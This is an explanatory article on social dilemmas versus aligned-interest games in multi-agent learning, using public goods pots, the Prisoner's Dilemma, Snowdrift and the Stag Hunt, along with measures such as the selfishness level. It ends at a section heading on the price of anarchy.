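# Social dilemmas and aligned-interest games in multi-agent learning

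## Games, returns and learning agents

Multi-agent learning is machine learning in which several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment. An agent is anything that picks actions and receives a numerical reward for what follows. It is usually a computer program, though the same theory covers people, firms and states. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, which raises the question of whether the group does well when every agent pursues its own return. This question does not arise with a single learner.

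In some games, an agent that raises its own return also raises the group's, so the agents' interests are aligned. In a social dilemma, everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each player has some incentive to defect. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) lists fisheries, the atmosphere, public infrastructure and healthcare among the goods that depend on people overcoming such dilemmas. Agents with aligned interests can still fail to cooperate, so a failure of cooperation does not prove that their interests conflict.

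### A shared pot

Suppose two agents hold 4 coins each. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pay all 4 into a shared pot or keep them. A banker then multiplies whatever is in the pot by 1.5 and gives each agent half, even if that agent paid nothing.

Two agents each have 4 coins and choose whether to pay them into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally. This is a game because it has players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a number, called a payoff or return, for every combination of actions. If both pay, the pot grows from 8 coins to 12 and each agent ends with 6. If only one pays, the pot grows from 4 to 6, so the payer ends with 3 and the other agent with 7. If neither pays, each still has 4. Welfare, the sum of all the returns, is 12, 10 and 8 in the three cases. Paying is the cooperative action and keeping the coins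 is defection.

An agent's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. If the other agent pays, keeping earns 7 and paying earns 6. If the other agent keeps, keeping earns 4 and paying earns 3. Keeping is the best response either way, which makes it a dominant action. It earns more because each coin an agent pays into the pot brings back only three quarters of a coin to that agent.

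A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every agent plays a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its choice alone. In this game, the only equilibrium is for both agents to keep. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, although the agents may have to randomise between actions.

An equilibrium can be worse for every agent than another possible outcome. If both agents switch from keeping to paying, each goes from 4 to 6. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Neither agent can make it alone, because a lone payer drops to 3. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. This is a weak standard, since even the lopsided outcome of 7 and 3 meets it, because any change would leave the keeper with less.

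Researchers therefore usually track welfare as well, and the choice of measure matters. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, mention the worst-off agent's return as an alternative to the sum. Having one payer instead of none raises the sum from 8 to 10 but lowers the worst-off agent's return from 4 to 3.

Small changes to the banker's rule produce very different games. In a rich pot, the banker multiplies the coins by 3 instead of 1.5. In an all-or-nothing pot, the banker triples the coins if both agents pay and confiscates them otherwise.

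| Who pays | Weak pot (×1.5) | Rich pot (×3) | All-or-nothing pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 each | 12 each | 12 each |
| One | payer 3, keeper 7 | payer 6, keeper 10 | payer 0, keeper 4 |
| Neither | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |

Paying is dominant in the rich pot because it earns 12 rather than 10 if the other agent pays, and 6 rather than 4 if the other keeps. When one agent keeps and the other pays, the relevant comparison is between the keeper's 10 and the 12 it would have earned by paying. Comparing the two agents with each other can make keeping look better, because the keeper finishes ahead, 10 to 6.

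The all-or-nothing pot has no dominant action because each agent's best response is to do whatever the other does. "Both pay" and "both keep" are therefore equilibria (in a third, the agents randomise). Both agents prefer "both pay", which is worth 12, but an agent that expects the other to keep is right to keep too.

### Games that last

Most environments in which researchers train agents run for many steps, and agents' early actions change what is possible later. The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step, every agent observes the current state and picks an action. "Markov" means that each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state depend only on the current state and the joint action. The pot becomes a Markov game if its balance carries over between rounds and agents may also withdraw from it. The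 balance is the state, and a heavy withdrawal in one round leaves less to multiply in the next. Agents often observe only part of the state, and Du and colleagues note that this is the usual case in research on games where interests partly conflict.

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: given what it has observed, how likely is it to take each action? Its return is now a sum over the whole episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

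r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away is weighted at about 36% of an immediate one. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) also interpret γ as the probability that the game continues after each step. They stress that γ is part of the objective and should not be tuned like a setting of the algorithm, since changing it can change which policy is best. In the pot with a running balance, for example, an agent with γ near 0 has no reason to leave anything in the pot, while one with γ near 1 may have a good reason.

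The ideas from the one-shot pot carry over, with policies in place of single actions. Write π for the policies of all the agents together, πᵢ for agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and Uᵢ(π) for the return agent i can expect. Then:

- Welfare is W(π) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(π).
- A best response to π₋ᵢ is a πᵢ that makes Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) as large as possible.
- π is a Nash equilibrium if Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

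The "pay" action does not carry over to these environments. Barfuss and colleagues point out that agents in them usually have no ready-made cooperative action and must learn from scratch what cooperating consists of. Level-based foraging, a common test environment, is an example. Agents on a grid can move, wait or try to pick up an item, and some items are too heavy for one agent. To cooperate, an agent must walk to the heavy item, wait for a partner and lift at the same moment as the partner.

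### Learning from one's own reward or from a common one

The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to pretend that it is not a game. An independent learner runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The usual example is independent Q-learning, which dates from work by Ming Tan in 1993. The agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

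Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each update, rᵢ is the agent's reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The formula leaves out the other agents' actions, which causes problems because those actions also affect the rewards and the next state.

If an independent learner plays the weak pot with a partner who pays half the time, its estimates settle near 4.5 for paying and 5.5 for keeping. If the partner then learns to stop paying, the true values fall to 3 and 4. The banker's rule has not changed, but what the agent has learned about its environment is out of date. Because of this problem, called non-stationarity, the proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent do not generally extend to several agents learning together.

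Independent learning is still used because the obvious alternative, one learner that chooses for every agent, scales badly. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some agents fall between these extremes, watching what the others do and trying to predict it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) classes them as joint-action learners.

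An independent learner need not be selfish, because how an agent learns is separate from which reward it learns from. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, describes independent Q-learners that all receive one joint reward. A game in which every agent always receives the same reward is a common-reward game, and a designer can turn any game into one by making each agent's reward the group's welfare. In the weak pot, both agents would then receive 12 if both pay, 10 if one pays and 8 if neither does. Paying would add 2 to an agent's reward whatever the other agent does, so the dilemma would disappear.

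A common reward gives each agent a less clear signal about its own actions. In a common-reward version of foraging, every agent scores a point whenever anyone picks up an item, so an agent that stands still all episode may get the same reward as the one that did the work. Working out whose actions earned the reward is the credit assignment problem, and Du and colleagues report that it can leave some agents idle, which is known as the "lazy agent" problem. According to them, individual rewards are easier to learn from but allow social dilemmas.

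Albrecht and colleagues compared independent learners with a single central learner on a foraging task with two agents, a light item and a heavy one. The independent learners trained on their own rewards. An agent received a third of a point for picking up the light item alone, and each received a third for lifting the heavy one together. The central learner chose both agents' actions and trained on the sum of their rewards. Both methods learned the same optimal plan, in which one agent waits at the heavy item while the other collects the light one on the way. The independent learners improved faster because each had 6 actions to try in every state, while the central learner had 36 combinations. The comparison changes both the reward and the number of learners, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. It does show that agents maximising their own reward can reach the group's best plan in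 a task where helping with the heavy item also rewards the helper.

### From Schelling to two branches of research

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished games of pure conflict, pure common interest and mixed motives in 1960, when game theory was mostly about conflict. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980, a later edition of the 1960 book) plots every outcome of a two-player game as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes down, because what is better for one player is worse for the other. In a game of pure common interest, they lie on a line that slopes up. All other games are mixed-motive games, in which the line between at least one pair of points slopes up and the line between at least one other pair slopes down.

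Schelling complained that other theorists had dismissed the common-interest case as trivial. One of his counterexamples is a dropped telephone call, after which both people want to be reconnected but get a busy signal because they both call back.

The weak pot is a mixed-motive game by Schelling's test. Both agents gain by going from 4 each to 6 each, while swapping the roles of payer and keeper helps one and hurts the other. The rich pot is also mixed-motive for the same reasons, even though paying is dominant there. The category of mixed-motive games is therefore much wider than that of social dilemmas. Du and colleagues illustrate this with football. If players receive a bonus for each goal they score, the team game becomes mixed-motive, because a player may now shoot when a pass would be better, though goals still help the team. Offering a much larger sum to the first player to score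 an own goal creates a social dilemma.

Machine learning was slow to take up either common interest or mixed motives. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observed that the field's celebrated results in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft all came from games of pure conflict, which are rare among possible games. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players rank the outcomes of two actions each, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues also used keywords to sort multi-agent papers by type of game. Roughly 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, against 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. Keywords are a crude way to classify papers, but the gap is large. One likely cause is that two-player zero-sum games, where one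 side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are convenient to study because their equilibria are easy to compute and guarantee each player a minimum payoff.

By 2020 Dafoe and colleagues saw the field changing, with common-interest work on the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, and mixed-motive work on alliances and tax policy. In 2023 Du and colleagues described two main branches of research on cooperation. Team-based research studies coordination and credit assignment among agents that share one reward, while mixed-motive research studies social dilemmas among agents that each have their own reward. This split depends on how the designer distributes rewards, so a game like the rich pot counts as mixed-motive even though it contains no dilemma.

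### Why the difference matters in practice

Two trained agents can end up with 4 coins each in any of the three pots, but the remedy differs. In the weak pot, the agents have learned the behavior their rewards favor, so the developer needs to change the payoffs or let the agents make binding agreements. In the rich pot, the agents have not yet found their own best action, so the developer should check how long training ran and how much the agents explored. In the all-or-nothing pot, each agent is responding correctly to the other, and a single believable message ("I will pay") could be enough to change the outcome.

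*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, from conflict, a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. For miscoordination, it recommends work on communication, conventions and the modelling of other agents. Its recommendations for conflict are mostly different: incentives that agents give one another, ways to establish trust, and rules that govern agents from outside.

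They also ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, which require cars to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull to the left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unmodified models. Both models had the same goal, so changing their incentives would not have helped.

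Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but they don't expect this of conflict, where greater capability may make outcomes worse. A stronger pair of models could well agree on which way to pull over. In the weak pot, a stronger reward-maximiser would just learn sooner that it earns more by keeping its coins.

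## When a game is a social dilemma and when interests are aligned

The three pots offer the same two actions and differ only in what the banker pays, so only the payoffs can determine which of them is a dilemma. Four numbers describe any two-action game that looks the same to both players. Each player receives R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S (sucker) and the defector receives T (temptation). The weak pot has R = 6, S = 3, T = 7 and P = 4.

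### The four inequalities

The most common test comes from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, applied it to learning agents. A game is a social dilemma if its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P
2. R > S
3. 2R > T + S
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both

Condition 1 rules out games in which both players do better when both defect than when both cooperate. If the banker halves the pot, two players who pay in end with 2 coins each, while two who keep their coins end with 4 each, so agents that keep their coins have not failed.

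Condition 2 rules out games in which a cooperator would rather face a defector. An example is the turn-taking problem of two drivers who meet at a one-lane bridge, where waiting counts as cooperating. If both wait, nobody crosses. If one goes, even the driver who waited gets across sooner. Condition 2 is redundant, because the other three imply it. If S were at least as large as R, T would be below R by condition 3, and P would be below S by condition 1. There would then be neither greed nor fear, so condition 4 would fail.

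Condition 3 rules out games in which a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) traces it to 1965 work by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah. Without it, two players who meet repeatedly could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With R = 3, T = 7 and S = 0, for example, taking turns earns each player an average of 3.5 a round. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the only condition about what the group prefers. The others compare a single player's returns.

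The condition excludes some games that otherwise look like dilemmas. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* analyses a family of games that includes the one with R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0. In this game, a cooperator and a defector earn 7 in total, while two cooperators earn 6. In a large population that meets in random pairs, the average return peaks at about 3.06, when seven in eight players cooperate. Further cooperation lowers it, to 3 when everyone cooperates.

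Condition 4 rules out games in which nobody has a reason to defect. Greed is T − R, what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is P − S, what a player saves by defecting against a defector. Both are differences between payoffs, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* warns against reading them as emotions. In the weak pot, both equal 1.

### Four games

Greed and fear can each be present or absent, which gives four games. The numbers below for the first three come from Leibo and colleagues. Those for the Harmony game are illustrative and follow the ordering R > T > S > P, which *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) labels "no dilemma".

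| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, one defects |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Harmony | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | both cooperate |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one more whatever the other player does. The weak pot is a game of this kind.

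The Snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The best response is to do the opposite of the other player. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects a payoff of 1 + 2p from cooperating and 4p from defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if p is below one half.

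In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each does best by matching the other's choice. If the other hunter cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives an expected payoff of 4p and defecting gives 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better only if p is above one half. In the original story, the hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so T equals P. In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms also allows versions in which a lone hare hunter does slightly better because nobody competes for the hares. The all-or-nothing pot follows the original story, with T = P = 4.

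In the Harmony game, cooperating is the best response to either action. The rich pot belongs here.

If players never rank two outcomes equally, there are 12 distinct symmetric two-action games. Fatima and colleagues find that only the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt are dilemmas. They use Wim Liebrand's 1983 definition, which adds a requirement that the four inequalities lack. Each player must prefer the other to cooperate, whether the player itself cooperates or defects, so T must exceed P and R must exceed S.

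This extra requirement excludes some games that meet all four inequalities even though the players' interests are aligned. Suppose two programs must each pick a file format. Each earns 4 if both pick the new one, 3 if both pick the old one, and 0 if they pick different formats. With "new" as cooperation, R = 4, P = 3 and S = T = 0. This meets all four inequalities, because a player that expects the other to pick the old format has reason to "fear" picking the new one alone. Yet the two programs receive identical rewards in every outcome, so this is a common-reward game and their interests cannot conflict. The game fails Liebrand's requirement because T is below P.

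### One formula for dilemmas and aligned games

The pot with a plain multiplier is a public goods game, and nothing restricts it to two players or to a multiplier of 1.5. Let n agents hold c coins each. Each agent pays in all its coins or none, and the banker multiplies the pot by f and divides it equally. Agent i's return is then

uᵢ = (f/n) × (all coins paid in) + (coins that agent i kept)

In the standard public goods game, f lies between 1 and n. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) lets f take any positive value, which gives the extended public goods game. The researchers wanted a single game whose incentives range from opposed to aligned, so they could train agents that are unsure which situation they are in.

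What happens to one coin settles the incentives. An agent that pays it in gives up 1 and gets back f/n, so its own return changes by f/n − 1. The whole group gives up 1 and gets back f, so welfare changes by f − 1. Neither amount depends on what the others do. There are three cases:

- If f < 1, paying lowers both the agent's return and welfare.
- If 1 < f < n, paying lowers the agent's return and raises welfare.
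- If f > n, paying raises both.

The individual and the group disagree only in the middle range. Orzan and colleagues give the payoffs for two players with 4 coins each at several values of f, including one in each range:

| Who pays | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 each (total 4) | 6 each (total 12) | 14 each (total 28) |
| One | payer 1, keeper 5 (total 6) | payer 3, keeper 7 (total 10) | payer 7, keeper 11 (total 18) |
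| Neither | 4 each (total 8) | 4 each (total 8) | 4 each (total 8) |

At f = 0.5, the agent that pays loses 3 and the other gains 1, so the group loses 2. At f = 1.5, the payer loses 1 and the other gains 3, whereas at f = 3.5, the payer gains 3 and the other gains 7.

Whether the game is a dilemma depends on the number of players as much as on the multiplier. In the rich pot, each coin paid in returns 1.5 coins to each of the two agents. With four agents and the same multiplier, it would return only 0.75 to each, and the game would be a dilemma. Adding agents to an environment can therefore turn aligned interests into conflicting ones even if the reward rule stays the same.

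With two players, greed and fear both equal c(1 − f/2) in this game, so it can be a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Harmony game, but never a Snowdrift or a Stag Hunt. Experiments that vary only f therefore cover only the cases with a dominant action, where a player's best action does not depend on what the other player does.

### Same best action and same best outcome

"Aligned" can mean two things, and many games have one property without the other.

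A game has the *same best action* if each player has an action that is best both for that player and for the group, whatever the others do. In symbols, player i has an action aᵢ* such that, for every alternative aᵢ and every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions,

Uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) and W(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

If every player i takes aᵢ*, welfare is as high as it can be, because switching players to aᵢ* one at a time from any other outcome never lowers it. The players don't need to predict or trust one another, since aᵢ* is best for player i whatever the others do.

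A game has the *same best outcome* if some outcome a* is every player's favourite, so that Uᵢ(a*) ≥ Uᵢ(a) for every player i and every outcome a. Game theorists call the strict form, in which every player ranks a* above all other outcomes, a common-interest game. The outcome a* must be an equilibrium, because no player can improve on its own maximum. It also maximises welfare, since it maximises every term in the sum. However, the game may have other, worse equilibria, and a player that does its part of a* when the others don't may end up worse off.

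| Game | Meets the four inequalities | Same best action | Same best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, including public goods with n = 2 and 1 < f < 2 | yes | no | no |
| Snowdrift | yes | no | no |
| Stag Hunt | yes | no | yes |
| Choice of file format | yes | no | yes |
| Public goods with f < 1 | no | yes (keep) | no |
| Harmony, including public goods with f > n | no | yes (cooperate) | yes |

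In the row for f < 1, keeping is best for the agent and for the group, but each agent gets the most when it keeps and the other mistakenly pays. At f = 0.5, the keeper then gets 5 coins, compared with 4 if both keep.

In a common-reward game, the same outcome is always best for every agent, because they all receive the same reward. There may still be no single best action, as the file format example shows. A game can also have a shared best outcome without having common rewards. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but if only one hunts it, that hunter earns less than the one who catches a hare.

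In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define social dilemmas using a comparison close to the one behind "same best action". Cooperating must raise welfare whatever the others do, and everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The dilemma is strict if an individual always does better by defecting, and partial if they do better by defecting against at least one combination of the others' actions. By this test, the Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, and Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt are partial.

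The welfare requirement excludes some games that meet the four inequalities. In the all-or-nothing pot, a lone payer reduces the total from 8 to 4, so cooperating does not always help the group. Willis and colleagues also describe a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison. Total welfare is 6 if all three players cooperate, 7 if two do, 5 if one does, and 0 if none do. They compare it to a government that spends tax revenue well up to a point and wastes the rest. Each player has a reason to evade the tax, but the group does best when exactly one does, so the players must also work out who. Willis and colleagues class this as a dilemma combined with a coordination problem, and the coordination problem would remain even if the incentive to defect were removed.

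All these tests also depend on how one measures welfare. If the group's welfare is the return of its worst-off member, Willis and colleagues find that Snowdrift is still a dilemma, but the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt no longer are. In the latter two games, a player who cooperates against a defector is the worst-off member and receives less than either player would under mutual defection. The pot at f = 0.5 changes in the opposite direction. If one agent has already paid, a second payment lowers the sum of returns but raises the worst-off member's return from 1 coin to 2, so individual and group interests no longer agree.

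### The dispute over the Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt meets the four inequalities, and *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, includes it. But *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it under "aligned incentives". Of that benchmark's 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, 490 are Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 are Chicken games and 317 are Stag Hunts. Counting the Stag Hunt as a social dilemma therefore raises the share of dilemmas from 57% to 77%.

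The case against calling the Stag Hunt a dilemma is that no player has to give anything up. Xu and colleagues calculate how much weight a player must put on other people's payoffs before mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, that weight is zero because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Robyn Dawes's early definition also excludes the game, because it requires a dominant action that leaves everyone worse off when everyone takes it, and the Stag Hunt has no dominant action.

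In *The psychology of social dilemmas*, Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) count the stag hunt as a social dilemma because defecting is sometimes tempting and everyone is worse off if everyone defects. They accept that it may not seem like a dilemma, since the best outcome for each player is also the best for the pair. But a hunter who expects the other to chase hares does better by chasing hares too, and two hunters who reason this way get 1 each instead of 4. Skyrms similarly treats the game as a conflict between risk and mutual benefit, and as a question of trust.

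The two sides agree on the payoffs and the equilibria but disagree about whether a dilemma requires every equilibrium to be bad or only one. In 1998, Peter Kollock used the broader definition, which counts any game with an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than they could be. Willis and colleagues object that this definition includes pure coordination games. If two players each earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, one equilibrium has both choosing at random, so each earns half a point on average instead of 1, even though their incentives don't conflict.

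That objection also weighs against using the four inequalities as a test of conflicting interests, since the file-format game meets them. They are better read as a test of whether self-interested players could end up defecting even though they would all prefer mutual cooperation. The sign of greed is more informative about the narrower question of whether a player must sacrifice something to reach the best outcome. Greed is positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift and negative in the Stag Hunt.

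Cobben and colleagues' label is looser than either sense of alignment. It also covers the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different venues. Their favourite outcomes differ, and the best choice for each depends on what the other does. Like the Stag Hunt, the game has an equilibrium that maximises welfare. Cobben and colleagues call the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken social dilemmas because none of their equilibria maximises welfare.

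### Labels at the edges of the public goods game

Orzan and colleagues call the game "fully competitive" when f is below 1 and describe the incentives as fully misaligned. In multi-agent learning, "competitive" usually means zero-sum, and Du and colleagues use it that way. The extended public goods game comes close to zero-sum only at f = 1, where the total is 8 coins in every outcome and paying moves 2 coins from one agent to the other. At f = 0.5, the total ranges from 4 to 8 coins, and both agents lose coins if they both pay instead of keeping.

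The experiment's design reflects this agreement. Orzan and colleagues give agents reputations, which normally depend on whether they cooperate with partners in good standing. They freeze these reputations when f is below 1, because contributing would then benefit neither the individual nor the group. At f = 0.5, an agent that keeps its coins maximises the group's welfare as well as its own payoff. If every agent did so, a researcher who counts contributions as cooperation would record complete failure, even though the group earned as much as it could.

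The upper edge, f = n, is also hard to label. Orzan and colleagues' ranges place it in both the mixed-motive and the cooperative class. A later paper on the same game, *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), places it only in the cooperative class. With two players and f = 2, an agent has 8 coins if the other pays and 4 if the other keeps, whatever it does. Paying costs the agent nothing and gives the other 4 coins. All four outcomes are equilibria, with totals from 8 to 16 coins. There is no greed and no fear, so this is not a dilemma, and if ties are allowed, paying counts as a best action for both the agent and the group. But an agent that learns only from its own reward gets no signal in favour of paying.

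### Doing well and coming first

Everything so far assumes that an agent cares about its own return, not how it compares with others'. At f = 3.5, as in the rich pot, a lone payer gets 7 coins, which is more than the 4 it would have by keeping its coins but less than the free rider's 11.

An agent that cares only about its lead over the other agent would keep its coins. If it pays alone, it finishes 4 behind, and if it keeps alone, it finishes 4 ahead. Otherwise the two tie. Keeping is therefore the dominant action for such an agent, and raising f does not change this. Both agents get the same share of the pot, so the gap between a lone payer and a keeper is always the 4 coins that the payer gave up.

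Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose an agent values its own return minus β times the other's. At f = 3.5, paying adds 3 coins to its own return and 7 to the other's, so it still prefers to pay as long as β is below 3/7. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt fails at a lower β. Against a cooperator, hunting the stag is worth 4 − 4β and hunting the hare is worth 3. Once β exceeds 1/4, hunting the stag together, the outcome both players originally liked best, is no longer an equilibrium, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Van Lange and colleagues suggest that people might defect in a Stag Hunt either because they want to compete or because they expect the other person to compete.

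They also describe a psychological theory that separates the payoffs a situation provides from the ones people act on after taking other concerns into account. The same distinction applies to learning agents. A developer may write a Harmony game into the environment and then keep only the higher scorer from each pair for the next round of training. Selection then favours agents that outscore their partners, and at f = 3.5 those are the ones that keep their coins.

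## Measuring the gap between individual and group returns

The two-player pot is a Prisoner's Dilemma at both f = 1.1 and f = 1.9, but an agent loses 45% of every coin it pays in at f = 1.1 and only 5% at f = 1.9. Classifying games only as dilemmas or non-dilemmas misses this difference. Several measures quantify the gap. They can differ on which of two games is worse, because some describe what it would take to make agents cooperate and others what the group loses if they don't.

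### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much weight agents would have to give to the group. They add a fraction a of welfare to each agent's return, so that agent i maximises

Uᵢ + aW

The selfishness level is the smallest a ≥ 0 at which some welfare-maximising outcome is a pure-strategy equilibrium.

In the weak pot, welfare is highest, at 12, when both agents pay. With the added term, an agent values this outcome at 6 + 12a. If it keeps its coins instead, it gets 7 and welfare falls to 10, so it values the new outcome at 7 + 10a. Paying is at least as good once a reaches 0.5. This threshold equals the agent's gain from keeping its coins (1 coin) divided by the group's loss (2 coins), a ratio Apt and Schäfer call the appeal factor. They prove that if a single outcome has the highest welfare, the selfishness level is the largest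 appeal factor of any profitable deviation from it, or zero if no deviation is profitable.

For a symmetric two-action game that meets the four inequalities, this means

a = (T − R) / (2R − T − S) if T > R, and a = 0 otherwise.

*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives a version of this formula that holds when S = 0. Subtracting S from every payoff puts any such game in that form without changing its selfishness level.

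In the public goods game, suppose everyone pays and one agent then holds back a coin. It gains 1 − f/n and the group loses f − 1, so

a = (1 − f/n) / (f − 1) for 1 < f < n.

In a two-player public goods game, the selfishness level is 4.5 when the multiplier f is 1.1, 0.5 when f is 1.5 and about 0.06 when f is 1.9. With four players and f = 1.5, it is 1.25. Apt and Schäfer point out that people in experiments are likewise more tempted to free ride as the group grows and less tempted as the multiplier rises.

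The level does not measure how much agents would gain by cooperating. At f = 1.01, two agents would need a = 49.5, even though full cooperation would earn each of them only 0.04 coins more. At f = 1, the level drops to zero, because keeping their coins is then an equilibrium and no outcome has higher welfare.

The level can also be infinite in games where agents come close to the best outcome. Apt and Schäfer show this for a tragedy of the commons in which each player takes a share x of a resource and earns x × (1 − the total taken). Welfare is highest when the players take half the resource in total, which is a quarter each if two players split it equally. If one of them takes 0.01 more, it gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. The appeal factor grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so no finite a makes the best outcome an equilibrium. But at a = 1,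 the equilibrium already yields 98% of the highest possible welfare, compared with 89% at a = 0.

### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues measure how much of its own reward an agent can keep. Under reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its return and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. It ends up with

Uᵢ′ = sUᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' returns)

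Agents share nothing at s = 1, while at s = 1/n each receives the group's average return, so whatever raises welfare also raises every agent's return. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is a best response whatever the others do. A high level means that a little sharing is enough to make cooperating a best response. For social dilemmas as Willis and colleagues define them, in which cooperating always raises welfare, the level lies between 1/n and 1.

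In the public goods game, paying in one coin changes an agent's own return by f/n − 1, and the agent keeps a share s of that change. Each of the other agents gains f/n and passes on (1 − s)/(n − 1) of it. These contributions add up to (1 − s)f/n, so the agent's total change is

s(f/n − 1) + (1 − s)f/n = f/n − s

Paying is therefore a best response when s is at most f/n, so the self-interest level is f/n for 1 < f < n. With two players and f = 1.5, each can keep up to 0.75 of their returns and paying is still a best response.

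A formula connects the two levels in this game. An agent that maximises Uᵢ + aW gives weight 1 + a to its own return and a to each of the others'. Dividing all the weights by their sum, 1 + na, does not change its choices, and the result is reward exchange with

s = (1 + a) / (1 + na)

At a = 0.5 and n = 2, s = 1.5/2 = 0.75. Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level does not explain the source of the additional reward. Apt and Schäfer use this rescaling to show that no additional reward is needed, because a designer can get the same equilibrium by redistributing the existing welfare.

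The formula does not hold in every game, because the selfishness level requires only that the best outcome be an equilibrium, while the self-interest level requires cooperation to be dominant. In the Stag Hunt, the formula would convert a = 0 to s = 1, but a hunter who expects the other to chase hares will hunt the stag only if s is at most 2/3. The formula can also fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma because of fear of the other player defecting. If P rises from 1 to 1.5 in the version with R = 3, S = 0 and T = 4, the selfishness level stays at 0.5, but the self-interest level falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

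The two levels can also change differently with group size. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives 2 to every other player. The selfishness level falls from 1 with two players to 1/17 with ten, which Apt and Schäfer interpret as the dilemma becoming less acute. The self-interest level is 2/3 in both cases. The selfishness level falls because it is a fraction of total welfare, and in this game each act of cooperation adds more to that total in a larger group.

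### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

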